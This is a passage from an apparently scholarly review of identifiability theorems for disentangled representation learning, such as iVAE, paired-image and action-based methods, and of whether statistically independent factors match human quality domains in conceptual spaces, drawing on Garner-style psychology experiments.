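The impossibility theorem applies to a learner that sees single pictures without labels and assumes nothing about how the factors produce them. Researchers get around it either by giving the learner more information, such as the date of each picture or a second picture of the same scene, or by restricting the process that turns factors into data. In both cases, they try to prove that any model that fits the data must have the right factors, apart from certain harmless changes. Theorems differ in which changes they allow, and this difference matters for quality domains.

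### Grades of identifiability

A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Under the strict definition that Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) give in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, two different settings of a model's parameters can never produce the same distribution of data. Deep networks rarely satisfy this definition. For instance, swapping two latent variables and adjusting the decoder to match changes the parameters but not the distribution of data. Theorems therefore usually establish identifiability only "up to" some class of changes.

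Suppose the true factors z consist of three dimensions of colour, c, and two of position, p. A hat marks what the network learns.

| Grade | What the network learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a linear map | ẑ = Az + b, with A invertible | Which directions belong to which factor |
| Up to reordering and rescaling | Each ẑᵢ is an invertible function of one true factor | The order of the factors and the scale of each |
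| Up to blocks | ĉ = h(c) and p̂ = k(p), with h and k invertible | The axes and distances inside each group |

"Rescaling" here includes uneven stretching, as when a network stores the logarithm of size. The definition of the block grade comes from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) and requires the learned block to contain all the information about the true block and nothing else.

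The block grade matches a domain most closely, since many different sets of axes can describe the same group of dimensions. A network that recovers the factors up to a linear map contains the colour domain but doesn't separate it from position, because each of its numbers may mix the two. If a network recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling, it separates all five dimensions but doesn't show that three of them belong together.

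The match is incomplete, because h can bend and stretch colour space in any way that keeps it invertible. The region for "red" might be convex in c but crescent-shaped in ĉ, and would then fail criterion P. A linear map keeps convex regions convex, even when it mixes domains. The ideal guarantee for conceptual spaces would separate the blocks and leave only a linear map unknown inside each.

### Time, place or class as an auxiliary variable

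Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each picture comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a time or a class label, and that the factors are independent once this variable is known. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on this variable, but otherwise trains like an ordinary VAE.

To see why this helps, suppose the fruit pictures come from two orchards. In the first, hue has a variance of 4 and size a variance of 1, and in the second the variances are swapped. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees, as in the previous section, gives two mixtures of hue and size with a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the first orchard and −1.5 in the second. If the learner pools equal numbers of pictures from each orchard, the covariances cancel and the mixtures look uncorrelated. If the learner is also given the orchard each picture came from, it can reject the mixtures,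 because they are not independent within either orchard.

The general theorem also covers nonlinear mixing, but it needs more than two orchards. For n factors, each governed by k parameters that depend on the auxiliary variable, it requires nk + 1 values of that variable whose effects differ enough. Five normally distributed factors whose means and variances both change would need 11 orchards. Apart from noise, different factor values must also produce different pictures. Certain functions of the factors are then recoverable up to a linear map, and under mild further conditions the factors themselves are recoverable up to reordering and rescaling.

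An important exception occurs when the factors are normally distributed and only their means differ between orchards. Each orchard then gives a cloud of the same shape in a different place. Suitable rescaling makes all the clouds round, and they stay round when the whole arrangement is rotated, so the linear mixture cannot be removed.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial time series with five factors, cut into 40 segments that served as the auxiliary variable. Its latent variables had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true factors, while a VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. They also applied iVAE to brain scans of the hippocampus. The true factors there are unknown, so they could only compare the resulting causal graph with anatomy, and two of its links were anatomically impossible as direct connections. The published paper extended the guarantee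 to discrete data, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that iVAE's prior is restrictive because it cannot represent dependencies between factors. This is a serious problem for concepts, because Criterion C treats correlations between factors as part of the concept. If the auxiliary variable is the name of the fruit, iVAE requires the factors to be independent among bananas, but a banana's colour and sweetness are correlated. The most natural label therefore violates the assumption the method depends on.

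### Two pictures that differ only in colour

Pairs of pictures provide another kind of information. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, divide disentanglement into two requirements. For colour, they are:

- **Consistency:** if the colour latents stay fixed, the colour in the picture stays fixed, whatever the other latents do.
- **Restrictiveness:** changing the colour latents changes nothing in the picture except its colour.

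Suppose a learner gets many pairs of pictures, each showing the same fruit in the same place in two colours, and knows that only colour differs. It trains a generator that, for each pair, draws the position latents once and the colour latents twice, until the generated pairs have the same distribution as the real ones. This guarantees restrictiveness for colour, as Shu and colleagues prove, but not consistency.

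A small example shows what can go wrong. Take ten hues in a circle and ten columns, with every combination equally likely, and a generator that sets

hue = colour latent + column (mod 10)

The colour latent is hue minus column, modulo 10, the same "grue"-like variable that the symmetry-based definition allowed. For a pair in column 3 with hues 2 and 7, the colour latents are therefore 9 and 4. The generator can produce every such pair as often as it occurs in the data. But if the first fruit moves to column 4 and keeps its colour latent of 9, its hue changes from 2 to 3.

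Pairs that share a colour but differ in position prevent hue from depending on position. If it did, the generator would draw the two pictures in different hues, even though it has to use the same colour latent for both. Training on these pairs together with pairs that differ only in colour recovers colour as a block. The learner can also combine pairs that differ in more than one factor. If some differ in colour and position and others in colour and size, training on both guarantees restrictiveness for colour, the only factor that changes in both sets. Restrictiveness means that changing the colour latent changes only the colour.

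Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each with supervision aimed at one of the two requirements for a single factor. Models that met one requirement tended to meet the other too. The supervision doesn't guarantee this, so it must come from the networks' inductive bias. They suspect this tendency has led researchers to believe that pairs sharing a factor are enough to disentangle it. Models trained with suitable pairs for every factor had consistently high MIG scores on five datasets.

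### When nobody knows what changed

In a video, nobody labels which factors differ between two frames. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can recover the factors from such pairs, up to reordering and rescaling, knowing only how many factors changed. The proof requires the factors to be independent and each pair to share a random subset of them. For every factor, there must also be some chance that the subsets shared by two randomly drawn pairs overlap in that factor alone.

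This condition determines which factors the learner can separate and which it can recover only as a block. If hue, saturation and brightness always change together, no two pairs have hue alone in common, so the learner can recover colour only as a whole.

Their algorithm doesn't need the number either. For each latent variable, it calculates the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two pictures. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest values and treats every latent variable below it as shared. For each shared variable, it replaces the two distributions with an average. The decoder then has to rebuild both pictures.

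An encoder halfway through training might receive images of a red fruit and a green one that are otherwise alike. If the encoder's noise always has a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is twice the squared difference between the means. The threshold is 6.48 / 2 = 3.24.

| Latent variable | Mean, red fruit | Mean, green fruit | Divergence | What the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1.0 | −0.8 | 6.48 | Separate values |
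| z₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 for both |
| z₃ | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.32 | −0.4 for both |
| z₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 for both |

Before averaging, z₃ contained some information about colour. Once z₃ is averaged, the decoder can distinguish red from green only through z₁, so training moves the colour information there. Training on pairs that share a colour but differ in position similarly moves position information out of z₁.

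The threshold is less suited to a domain with several dimensions. Suppose the green fruit is also slightly paler, and z₂ encodes saturation with a difference of 1 between the means. Its divergence of 2 is below the threshold, so the program averages away a real change. Locatello and colleagues remark that the rule always finds the right number of changes once the encoder is disentangled, but this example shows that the changes must also be similar in size.

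"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 unsupervised models, on five datasets that included MPI3D's photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs consistently did better, especially when few factors changed between the two images. Reconstruction error on the pairs also identified good runs without labels, which no measure had done reliably for unsupervised models. However, a program chose the pairs from known factor values, even for the photographs, so no model was tested on the changes in an actual video.

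Chen and Batmanghelich (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, ask a person instead. The user judges how similar two examples are with respect to one factor, with either yes or no or a number, and the VAE learns from these judgements. Psychologists find phenomenal dimensions from much the same kind of data. But the user has to choose the factor before judging, so the network acquires a dimension that somebody already had in mind. (Word labels can serve a similar purpose, as in the Conceptual VAE, which a later section describes.)

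### Altered copies of one picture

A program can also make its own pairs by cropping, blurring or recolouring a picture, then train an encoder to give both versions the same code. A code that is the same for both versions can't contain anything the program changed. A constant code would also meet this condition, so training must reward codes that distinguish different pictures, which makes the encoder include what the program left unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the unchanged part "content" and the rest "style", and prove that such training can recover the content as a block, even if the content variables depend on one another.

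The alterations therefore determine what the block contains. Recolouring is a common choice, and it makes colour part of the style, so the guarantee covers everything except colour. Isolating colour would require keeping the colours and changing the shape, size and position. This could be done with pictures of fruit, but it would defeat the usual purpose of the training, which is to recognise objects.

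### Actions that change only a few things

An agent that acts on the world naturally collects pairs of pictures and a record of what it did between them. Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, assume that each action influences only a few factors. They fit a graph of which actions influence which latent variables and penalize the number of arrows. The same idea applies to influences over time, where each factor depends on only a few factors from the moment before.

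Suppose an agent can dye a fruit or inflate it, and a graph has an arrow from each action to every latent variable it changes. If the latent variables are hue and size, the graph needs two arrows, one for each action. If they are 45-degree mixtures of hue and size, each action changes both variables, so the graph needs four. A penalty on the number of arrows therefore favours hue and size. In the grid world of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a network that learned a full matrix for each move mixed x with y, and a penalty of this kind would have favoured separating them.

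Sparse graphs can also leave blocks of factors unseparated. An agent that paints fruit in many colours changes hue, saturation and brightness in varying proportions. The graph then needs three arrows from painting to colour whichever axes represent colour, so we can't choose among the axes by counting arrows. Lachapelle and colleagues call this kind of result partial disentanglement.

### Restricting how factors affect the picture

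Some recent theorems use no auxiliary variable and no pairs. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines factors by what they do to the data, so they may be strongly correlated, provided each can still vary a little on its own. It proposes several kinds of independence:

| Type | Condition on two factors | When it fails in pictures of objects |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel responds to both | Shadows, reflections, transparency or partial occlusion |
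| M | Neither factor's pixels include all of the other's | An object is visible only through its reflection |
| S | Mixing the factors always increases the total number of pixel responses | Only possible if more than half the affected pixels are shared (for one-dimensional factors) |
| H₂ | The picture is a sum of one picture per factor | Usually with shadows, reflections or partial occlusion |

An example from the paper illustrates type S. Two factors each affect three of five pixels, with one pixel in common:

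factor 1: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)  factor 2: (0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

The two factors each have three nonzero entries, six in total, and they share one pixel. Subtracting one factor from the other cancels the shared pixel but leaves four nonzero entries, so replacing either factor with the difference raises the total to seven. Any other mixture of the two also gives a higher total than the original pair.

For each type, the paper proves that a decoder with the same kind of independence recovers the true factors up to blocks, given some technical conditions. Each factor must also be irreducible, meaning it can't be divided into smaller independent parts. Together, these requirements closely resemble the definition of a domain as a group of dimensions that can't be separated from one another but can be separated from all others.

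The groups are very different, though. A fruit's hue affects all of its pixels, and a small change in its size affects only some of those same pixels, apart from those at the very edge. Hue and size therefore fail the tests for types D and S, and in general for M and H₂. The method puts everything about an apple in one block and everything about a pear in another. People instead use one colour domain for both fruits and separate it from size. The method finds objects rather than domains, and in discussing images, *Mechanistic Independence* treats each factor as an object with a position, shape and colour.

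Its tests used only synthetic data. The type S condition is too hard to optimise directly, so the tests on generated vectors used a substitute, which worked when few outputs were shared but often got stuck when many were. On pictures of two coloured balls that never overlapped, a decoder that added two images together scored 99.6 out of 100 for separating the balls.

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) allows every factor to affect every output but requires the effects to be sufficiently diverse. Roughly, each factor must strongly raise some output and strongly lower another. The method looks for a decoder that reconstructs the data and makes det(JᵀJ) as large as possible, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the latent variables. It caps the sum of the absolute values in each row of J at a constant so that these rates can't grow without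 limit.

With two factors and four outputs, J might have the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the absolute values in each row can sum to at most 1. Then det(JᵀJ) = 4. A 45-degree rotation turns the first row into (0.71, 0.71), which sums to 1.41. Shrinking the rows to meet the limit gives entries of ±0.5 and reduces the determinant to 1. The method selects the original factors because their determinant is larger. Nguyen and Fu prove that it recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling, without assuming independence or sparsity.

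Their method outperformed the alternatives on synthetic mixtures when there were many more outputs than factors. In one series with three factors, the average R² fell from 0.90 with 40 outputs to 0.55 with three outputs. They also recovered the activity of five regulatory proteins almost perfectly from the expression of 178 genes. The gene network came from published experiments on mice, but a simulator produced the measurements. The theory assumes noiseless data.

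### What labels can fix

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained to predict labels recovers the factors behind them. They assume that the probability of label y has the form

p(y|z) = softmax(Wz)

where each label has its own row of weights in W, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The rank of W, after subtracting the average row, is the number of dimensions that affect the labels. If the representation has at least that many dimensions, every optimal solution contains those dimensions up to a linear map. If it has fewer, the best solution is generally nonlinear and the guarantee fails.

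Under this assumption, the region where one label is more probable than another lies on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where a label is the most probable is convex. Zhou and Klindt don't discuss this consequence, but it means that the theorem in effect assumes the geometry that Gärdenfors predicts for colour words. If he is right about the regions and the probabilities have this form, a network trained on colour words should recover colour space up to a linear map, which keeps the regions convex.

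Zhou and Klindt also prove stronger results under further conditions. Each unit can encode one factor if the factors and the network's activations are never negative, there are exactly as many units as factors, and training favours low activity. If instead only a few factors are active at a time and the labels preserve enough information about them, another method can recover the individual factors from the linear mixture. They offer this as an explanation for why sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, succeed.

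Their tests on real systems are indirect because nobody knows the true factors. They predicted that units that respond to one recognisable thing would have closer counterparts in other systems. The prediction held in all 12 comparisons between vision models and, more weakly, in three small language models. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence, since similar units might reflect similar training rather than true factors.

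Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, are less optimistic about sparse autoencoders because different random seeds and dictionary sizes produce substantially different features from the same activations. They argue that nothing in the usual training objective requires a unique answer. They prove identifiability instead for the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how a language model's activations change from layer to layer. But the corresponding directions were worse than principal components at predicting the effects of interventions on one language task, which suggests that an identifiable quantity need not be a useful way to divide up what a model represents.

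### Which assumptions can researchers check?

Pairs are the easiest kind of extra information to check. Given new pairs that share a known factor, researchers can measure how much the corresponding latent variables differ within each pair and compare this with how much they differ between random pictures. Shu and colleagues point out that this check doesn't need the true factor values, unlike scores such as DCI and MIG. Someone must still know what the pairs share. With altered copies, this is known because a program made the change, though careless cropping can remove an object that was supposed to count as content.

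The independence assumption behind iVAE is harder to check, since it concerns factors that nobody has observed. Researchers can test whether the learned variables are independent within each class, but if they are not, the fault may lie in the training rather than the assumption. Among the restrictions on the generating process, type D is easy to reject, because a photograph with shadows is enough to rule it out. The assumption of sufficiently diverse effects is difficult to confirm, because J belongs to the unknown process. Zhou and Klindt say that whether a true sparse process exists is "perhaps a philosophical question".

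### Action, development and language

Of these sources, actions and the pairs they produce are most like what a child learns from. A child who pushes a red cup changes its position but not its colour. Pouring juice from a wide glass into a tall one changes the height of the liquid but not its volume, so seeing the juice before and after should help a child separate the two. Yet children see many drinks poured before they stop confusing height with volume. Either they don't compare the two glasses in the way the theorems assume, or learning from such pairs requires much more than seeing them.

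Language provides labels, which would play a large role if, as Freyd suggests, dimensions become neat because people share knowledge. But the theorem of Zhou and Klindt also implies that labels fix only the dimensions that affect the choice of word, and two labels can fix only one dimension. Speakers of a language with two basic colour terms still see all three dimensions of colour, so words can't be the only source of the colour domain.

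Actions can also let a learner separate factors more fully than people do. A painter who mixes grey into red paint changes its saturation but can leave its hue almost the same. With enough before-and-after pairs like this, a learner could recover hue and saturation as separate factors. People see such changes all their lives and still perceive the two as integral, so a lack of suitable pairs probably isn't why colour forms a single domain.

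## Are statistically independent factors the same thing as human quality domains?

Methods such as β-TCVAE are designed to find statistically independent latent variables, and several theorems about recovering the true factors assume that those factors are independent too. Quality domains depend instead on what people can judge separately. The word "independent" can mean statistically independent, separately judgeable, or causally independent.

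### Three kinds of independence

Two variables are statistically independent in a dataset if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are causally independent if either can change without changing the other. They are psychologically separable if a person can judge one while ignoring the other. Statistical independence depends on which examples are in the dataset, so adding or removing examples can create or destroy it. Causal independence depends on how the world works, and separability depends on the person judging.

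| Pair | Statistically independent? | Causally independent? | Separable for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation, in a set of paint chips with every combination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ripeness and colour, in fruit | No | No | Yes |
| Foot length and height, in a crowd | No | Yes, since neither causes the other | Yes |
| A heater's output and the temperature of a room with a thermostat | Nearly | No | Yes |

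Gärdenfors gives ripeness and colour as an example of dimensions that covary. Ripening changes a fruit's colour, but painting the fruit does not ripen it, and a person can still judge ripeness by squeezing the fruit in the dark. In a heated room, the thermostat raises the heater's output whenever it gets colder outside, so the room stays at about the same temperature. Output and room temperature therefore have almost no statistical relationship, even though the heater warms the room.

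A method that looks for statistical independence can therefore go wrong by splitting one human domain, as when it separates hue from saturation, or by mixing two, as when it combines ripeness with colour.

### How psychologists test for integral dimensions

The psychologist Wendell Garner developed the best-known test with Gary Felfoldy in 1970. Burns (2014), in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, describes the procedure. The experimenter makes four stimuli from two dimensions with two values each, such as colour chips that are light or dark and vivid or dull. People then sort the chips by brightness as fast as they can, under three conditions:

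1. **Control:** only brightness varies.
2. **Redundant:** brightness and saturation vary together, so every light chip is also vivid.
3. **Filtering:** all four combinations occur, and people have to ignore saturation.

With integral dimensions, people sort faster in the redundant condition than in the control condition, and slower in the filtering condition. Psychologists call the slowdown Garner interference. With separable dimensions, people take about the same time in all three conditions. Garner and Felfoldy found both effects for brightness and saturation, whichever one people sorted by. Neither effect appeared when brightness varied on one chip and saturation on another beside it.

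Another test uses similarity judgements. Suppose people rate a certain difference in brightness as 5 and a certain difference in saturation as 12. Two chips that differ in both ways should be 13 apart under the Euclidean rule and 17 apart under the city-block rule. Researchers often combine this test with multidimensional scaling, which uses only the ratings to place the stimuli as points in a space, so that the distances between points match the ratings as closely as possible.

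Under the city-block rule, two points 1 unit apart along an axis become 1.41 apart after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so only the right axes fit people's similarity ratings. Under the Euclidean rule, rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged, so researchers cannot tell from the ratings which axes people use. The same ambiguity arises for a VAE when the factors are normally distributed.

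In a third test, people choose which of three objects go together. *Developmental Trends in Free Classification* (Smith and Kemler, 1977) gives the example of a small black shape, a small white one, and a slightly larger light grey one. Someone who judges by overall similarity pairs the white shape with the grey one, while someone who attends to separate dimensions pairs the two small ones, because they match exactly in size. Adults mostly go by overall similarity when the objects vary in brightness and saturation, and by exact matches when they vary in brightness and size.

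Garner wanted several tests to agree before anyone called dimensions integral, since a label based on one test only restates that test's result. The distinction between integral and separable dimensions is also used in designing charts and maps. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026) reports that designers are advised to show different variables with separable features, and to use integral features when both features represent the same variable.

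### One colour patch or two

In *Perceptual separability and spatial models* (1968), Hyman and Well tested whether the right distance rule depends on the dimensions themselves or on how people see them. Eight people slid cards along trays, putting each card closer to a standard card the more similar the two looked. Hyman and Well then reconstructed the distances using scaling that assumed the Euclidean rule, and scored the errors. A perfectly Euclidean judge would score 0 and a perfect city-block judge 4.0.

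| What varied from card to card | Median score | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and saturation of one patch | 0.9 | Euclidean |
| Brightness of one patch and saturation of another | 4.0 | City-block |
| Saturation of each of two patches | 4.0 | City-block |
| Size of a circle and angle of a line inside it | 3.9 | City-block |

Brightness and saturation are integral when they belong to the same patch and separable when they belong to different patches. The third row is more surprising because people can judge the saturation of two patches separately, even though they presumably use the same colour domain for both. Floor hue and wall hue in Shapes3D are a similar pair. Separability is therefore good evidence of different domains only when the two values belong to the same object.

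One participant had noticed that each dimension took only four values and was counting steps instead of judging similarity, so Hyman and Well ran a second experiment in which 12 people saw no more than three cards at a time. Their judgements were noisier, and the scores for the separable pairs fell to between 1.6 and 2.7. Noise can therefore make separable dimensions look more Euclidean than they are. Hyman and Well concluded that the two rules are probably the ends of a continuum.

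### Mixed cases

Test results don't always match the definition of integral dimensions as ones that cannot occur without each other. A parallelogram always has both a size and an angle, yet Burns notes that these were among the first dimensions psychologists classified as separable. Garner treated constant coexistence as necessary for integrality, but this example shows that it is not sufficient. This weakens the case for treating horizontal and vertical position in dSprites as a single domain, since coexistence was the only argument for it.

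Pitch and loudness are a different kind of mixed case. In *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988) found that pitch and loudness passed all three tests for integrality. Yet people had less interference when sorting sounds by pitch or loudness than by a mixture of the two, which would not happen if they heard only an undivided whole. The same seems to be true of colour, where people find it easier to sort by saturation or brightness than by a 45-degree mixture of the two. So a network with rotated axes inside its colour subspace could match people's similarity judgements perfectly and still lack the axes that people find easiest to use.

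Some pairs of dimensions are integral in only one direction. Listeners can ignore a syllable's consonant when attending to its pitch, but they cannot ignore the pitch when attending to the consonant. In other cases, people notice something the experimenter did not intend to vary. With pairs of brackets, for example, people find it hard to attend to the left bracket alone, apparently because "()" looks like a closed shape and the other pairs do not.

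Perceived weight also depends on size. If two objects have the same mass, people consistently judge the larger one to be lighter, even when they know about the illusion. Geoffrey Bingham and colleagues found that the relation between size and mass in this illusion matches the one people use when they choose an object to throw as far as possible. People may therefore be perceiving how well an object would throw, which depends on both mass and size. If mass and size were the listed generative factors, a network that had learned this human dimension would get a lower disentanglement score.

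Johannesson remarks that the literature contains few clear cases of integral dimensions. The usual examples are colour and the pairing of pitch with loudness. Even for colour, Garner's test can give puzzling results. When Burns had people sort colour patches by one dimension, varying one irrelevant dimension caused the usual interference, but varying a second as well often improved performance, which none of the existing models predicted.

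### Redness and sweetness

A concept differs from a property partly because it includes correlations between domains. A learner that looks for independent variables can encode these correlations as dimensions.

Suppose a learner receives two numbers for each fruit, redness and sweetness, both standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because both rise as the fruit ripens, they have a correlation of 0.8. Now take two new variables:

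s = (redness + sweetness)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

d = (redness − sweetness)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

The covariance of s and d is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. If redness and sweetness are jointly normal, s and d are also independent, so their total correlation is zero, compared with 0.51 nats for redness and sweetness. A penalty on total correlation is therefore lower for s and d than for redness and sweetness. PCA would also find these two axes. Since s alone accounts for 90% of the variance, a network with room for only one variable would do best to keep s.

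The variable s is something like ripeness, and d is how red a fruit is relative to its sweetness. Other pairs are also uncorrelated, such as redness and (sweetness − 0.8 × redness), but redness and sweetness can't be such a pair because they are correlated.

Ripeness is a sensible thing to represent, and it is closer to the cause of the correlation than either colour or taste. But the learner represents ripeness instead of colour and taste. As with the rotated axes for hue and size, "red" then depends on both s and d, so it is no longer a property.

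The correlation also varies between concepts. Redness is a good guide to sweetness in strawberries but not in radishes. A person can associate a different correlation with each concept, because colour and taste remain separate domains, but the learner's axes have the correlation for strawberries built in. A radish that is 1.5 standard deviations redder than the average fruit and 1.5 less sweet has average "ripeness" (s = 0), but its d is almost five standard deviations from the mean.

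People can briefly show a similar effect. Stilp and Kluender (2012), in *Efficient Coding and Statistically Optimal Weighting of Covariance among Acoustic Attributes*, describe an experiment with mixtures of French horn and saxophone sounds. The sounds varied in how quickly they rose and faded and in which instrument they resembled more. When the two properties were correlated at 0.97, listeners soon became worse at telling apart sounds that broke the pattern, but they recovered by the end of the session. A network that performs PCA produced the same sequence, learning the shared direction first and the remaining one later. When the correlation was 0.54, listeners did not show this effect.

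Stilp and Kluender then weakened the correlation in several ways. Repeating the same mild exceptions more often made little difference, but adding more extreme exceptions had a substantial effect. For the fruit learner, a few radishes might therefore have more effect than many slightly unusual strawberries.

### What networks learn from correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied this problem in VAEs. Their example is foot length and body height, which are correlated among people, though people can easily imagine changing one without the other. A model with an independent latent variable for each would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data, so it would fit the data worse than a model that mixed the two factors.

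A model whose prior treats the latent variables as independent when the true factors are not can match the data perfectly only if its latent variables are entangled. The proof assumes that a smooth, reversible function can turn the factors into variables that follow the prior. When the factors are correlated, a disentangled model therefore fits the data worse than some entangled models, rather than exactly as well as infinitely many of them, as in Locatello and colleagues' theorem for independent factors.

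To see how much this matters in practice, Träuble and colleagues made five versions of standard datasets, each with one pair of correlated factors. They set the strength of the correlation with σ, which measures how far the examples spread around a straight line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained 2,880 models on these data without labels, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, and another 1,380 models on pairs of pictures.

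The entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors in the latent variables, so a lower score is better. The last column gives the median score for the uncorrelated pairs of factors in the same data at σ = 0.2.

| Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
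| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets, perhaps because the methods separated factors less well there to begin with. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one latent variable typically followed the correlation, changing size and angle together, and another varied across it. These correspond to s and d. Standard disentanglement scores averaged over all the factors did not reveal the problem.

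One of the mixed models could still reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in training, and its codes for these objects extended the pattern of its codes for familiar ones. This is a better result than Montero and colleagues obtained for missing combinations, but it comes from close inspection of a few models.

Träuble and colleagues tested two remedies. One uses labels available after training to fit a simple linear regression, which can recover the two true factors from the two mixed latent variables. With 100 labelled pictures, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the results were hardly better. The regression did not work when the mixture was spread over more than two latent variables, or when a factor such as object colour had no natural order.

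The other remedy, which needs no labels, is to train models on pairs of pictures that differ in one random factor, using the averaging method of Locatello and colleagues. The pairs still followed the correlation, so when only size changed, it usually changed very little. The models were nevertheless consistently better, and many had perfect disentanglement scores. Even a small change in one factor alone shows that the two correlated factors are causally independent, which the overall statistics obscure.

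For the fruit learner, such a pair could be two equally sweet strawberries, one slightly redder than the other. A video of a ripening strawberry would not help, because its colour and sweetness change together. The remedy therefore requires cases where the usual cause of the correlation is absent.

Labelling every factor does not solve the problem if the training objective still requires independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no method can store correlated factors in statistically independent subspaces, because the subspaces inherit the correlation. It proposes conditional independence instead, requiring subspaces to be independent only among examples that share a factor's value. Among equally red fruits, for example, any variation left in the colour subspace should be unrelated to the taste subspace. This suits conceptual spaces better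 because colour and taste can remain correlated across fruits while their subspaces stay separate.

### How children learn to separate dimensions

Gärdenfors sees no difference in principle between a child learning to tell volume from height and Newton separating mass from weight. Smith and Kemler tested children on size and brightness, which adults find easy to separate. They showed 30 children sets of three shapes and asked which two went together. For two types of set, five-year-olds chose the pair that matched exactly in size or brightness 40% and 34% of the time, eight-year-olds 57% and 50%, and eleven-year-olds 66% and 68%. The youngest children mostly chose the pair that was more similar overall, as adults do for brightness and saturation.

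The effect of one dimension on how fast children sort by another also changes with age. In a 1976 experiment by Bryan Shepp and Karyl Swartz, first-graders sorted pictures by colour or shape as if the two were integral. They were slower when the other dimension varied independently (interference) and faster when the two varied together (a redundancy gain). Fourth-graders showed neither effect.

Correlation can only partly explain why young children fail to separate some qualities. Taller glasses often hold more, so a learner that relied on statistics might well confuse height with volume. But size and brightness have no obvious correlation in everyday life, and five-year-olds still tend to treat them as a whole.

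Even young children seem to have some access to the separate dimensions. When Smith and Kemler asked children to explain their choices in a second experiment, even the five-year-olds talked about size and brightness. They suggest that the children may be able to analyse a shape into its dimensions with some effort, or that English has no other words for what they see. They predict that if English had a word for "bigger and brighter at once", five-year-olds would sometimes use it and eleven-year-olds would not.

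Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2025) question whether perception starts with undivided wholes. In *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli*, they point out a flaw in many older analyses of this task. Someone who looks only at brightness will choose the exact match when the matching shapes share a brightness, and often the more similar pair when they share a size instead. Over many trials, these choices look like a mixture of the two strategies. Attending to a single dimension could explain the eight-year-olds' results, which were close to 50%, but not so easily the five-year-olds', which were significantly below 50%.

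Edmunds and colleagues showed adults three red squares that varied in saturation and brightness, for either a tenth of a second or two seconds. People based more judgements on a single dimension when they had less time, the opposite of what we would expect if they start with a whole and then analyse it. In the first experiment, a single dimension best explained 12% of blocks of trials at the short duration and 2% at the long one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and their planned one had found no effect, but a second experiment gave similar figures of 14% and 1%. Overall similarity still best explained at least 85% of blocks at the short duration, so if people do combine the two dimensions, they usually do it very quickly.

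On this account, adults register saturation and brightness separately before combining them into a colour. Children could then have some dimensions from the start and learn which ones to combine and which to keep apart. A network could also have a colour domain if it encoded saturation and brightness in separate latent variables and its later layers always used them together. Researchers who looked only at the latent variables would find separate dimensions and miss the domain.

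## What has come of attempts to learn conceptual spaces with neural networks?

Several researchers have tried to use neural networks to build Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, rather than to separate factors in general. They start from the difficulty he described in 2004, that nobody knows the dimensions of most domains (shape is the usual example).

### From InfoGAN to human ratings of shape

Lucas Bechberger and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger proposed in *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) that a programmer define the colour domain by hand and that an InfoGAN learn the shape domain from unlabelled pictures. Each of the InfoGAN's latent variables would serve as one dimension of the shape domain. An apple would then be represented by a "red" region in the colour domain and a "round" region in the shape domain.

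They gave three reasons for choosing InfoGAN. First, its latent variables tend to be interpretable. Second, similar inputs should receive nearby codes, so distance between codes could stand for dissimilarity. Third, moving in a straight line between two of a GAN's codes gradually morphs one picture into another, so the points in between are meaningful, as Gärdenfors's convexity criterion requires. The second reason is the weakest, because "similar inputs" here means inputs with similar pixels. Moving a thin line by its own width changes every pixel it covers, but people still see the same shape.

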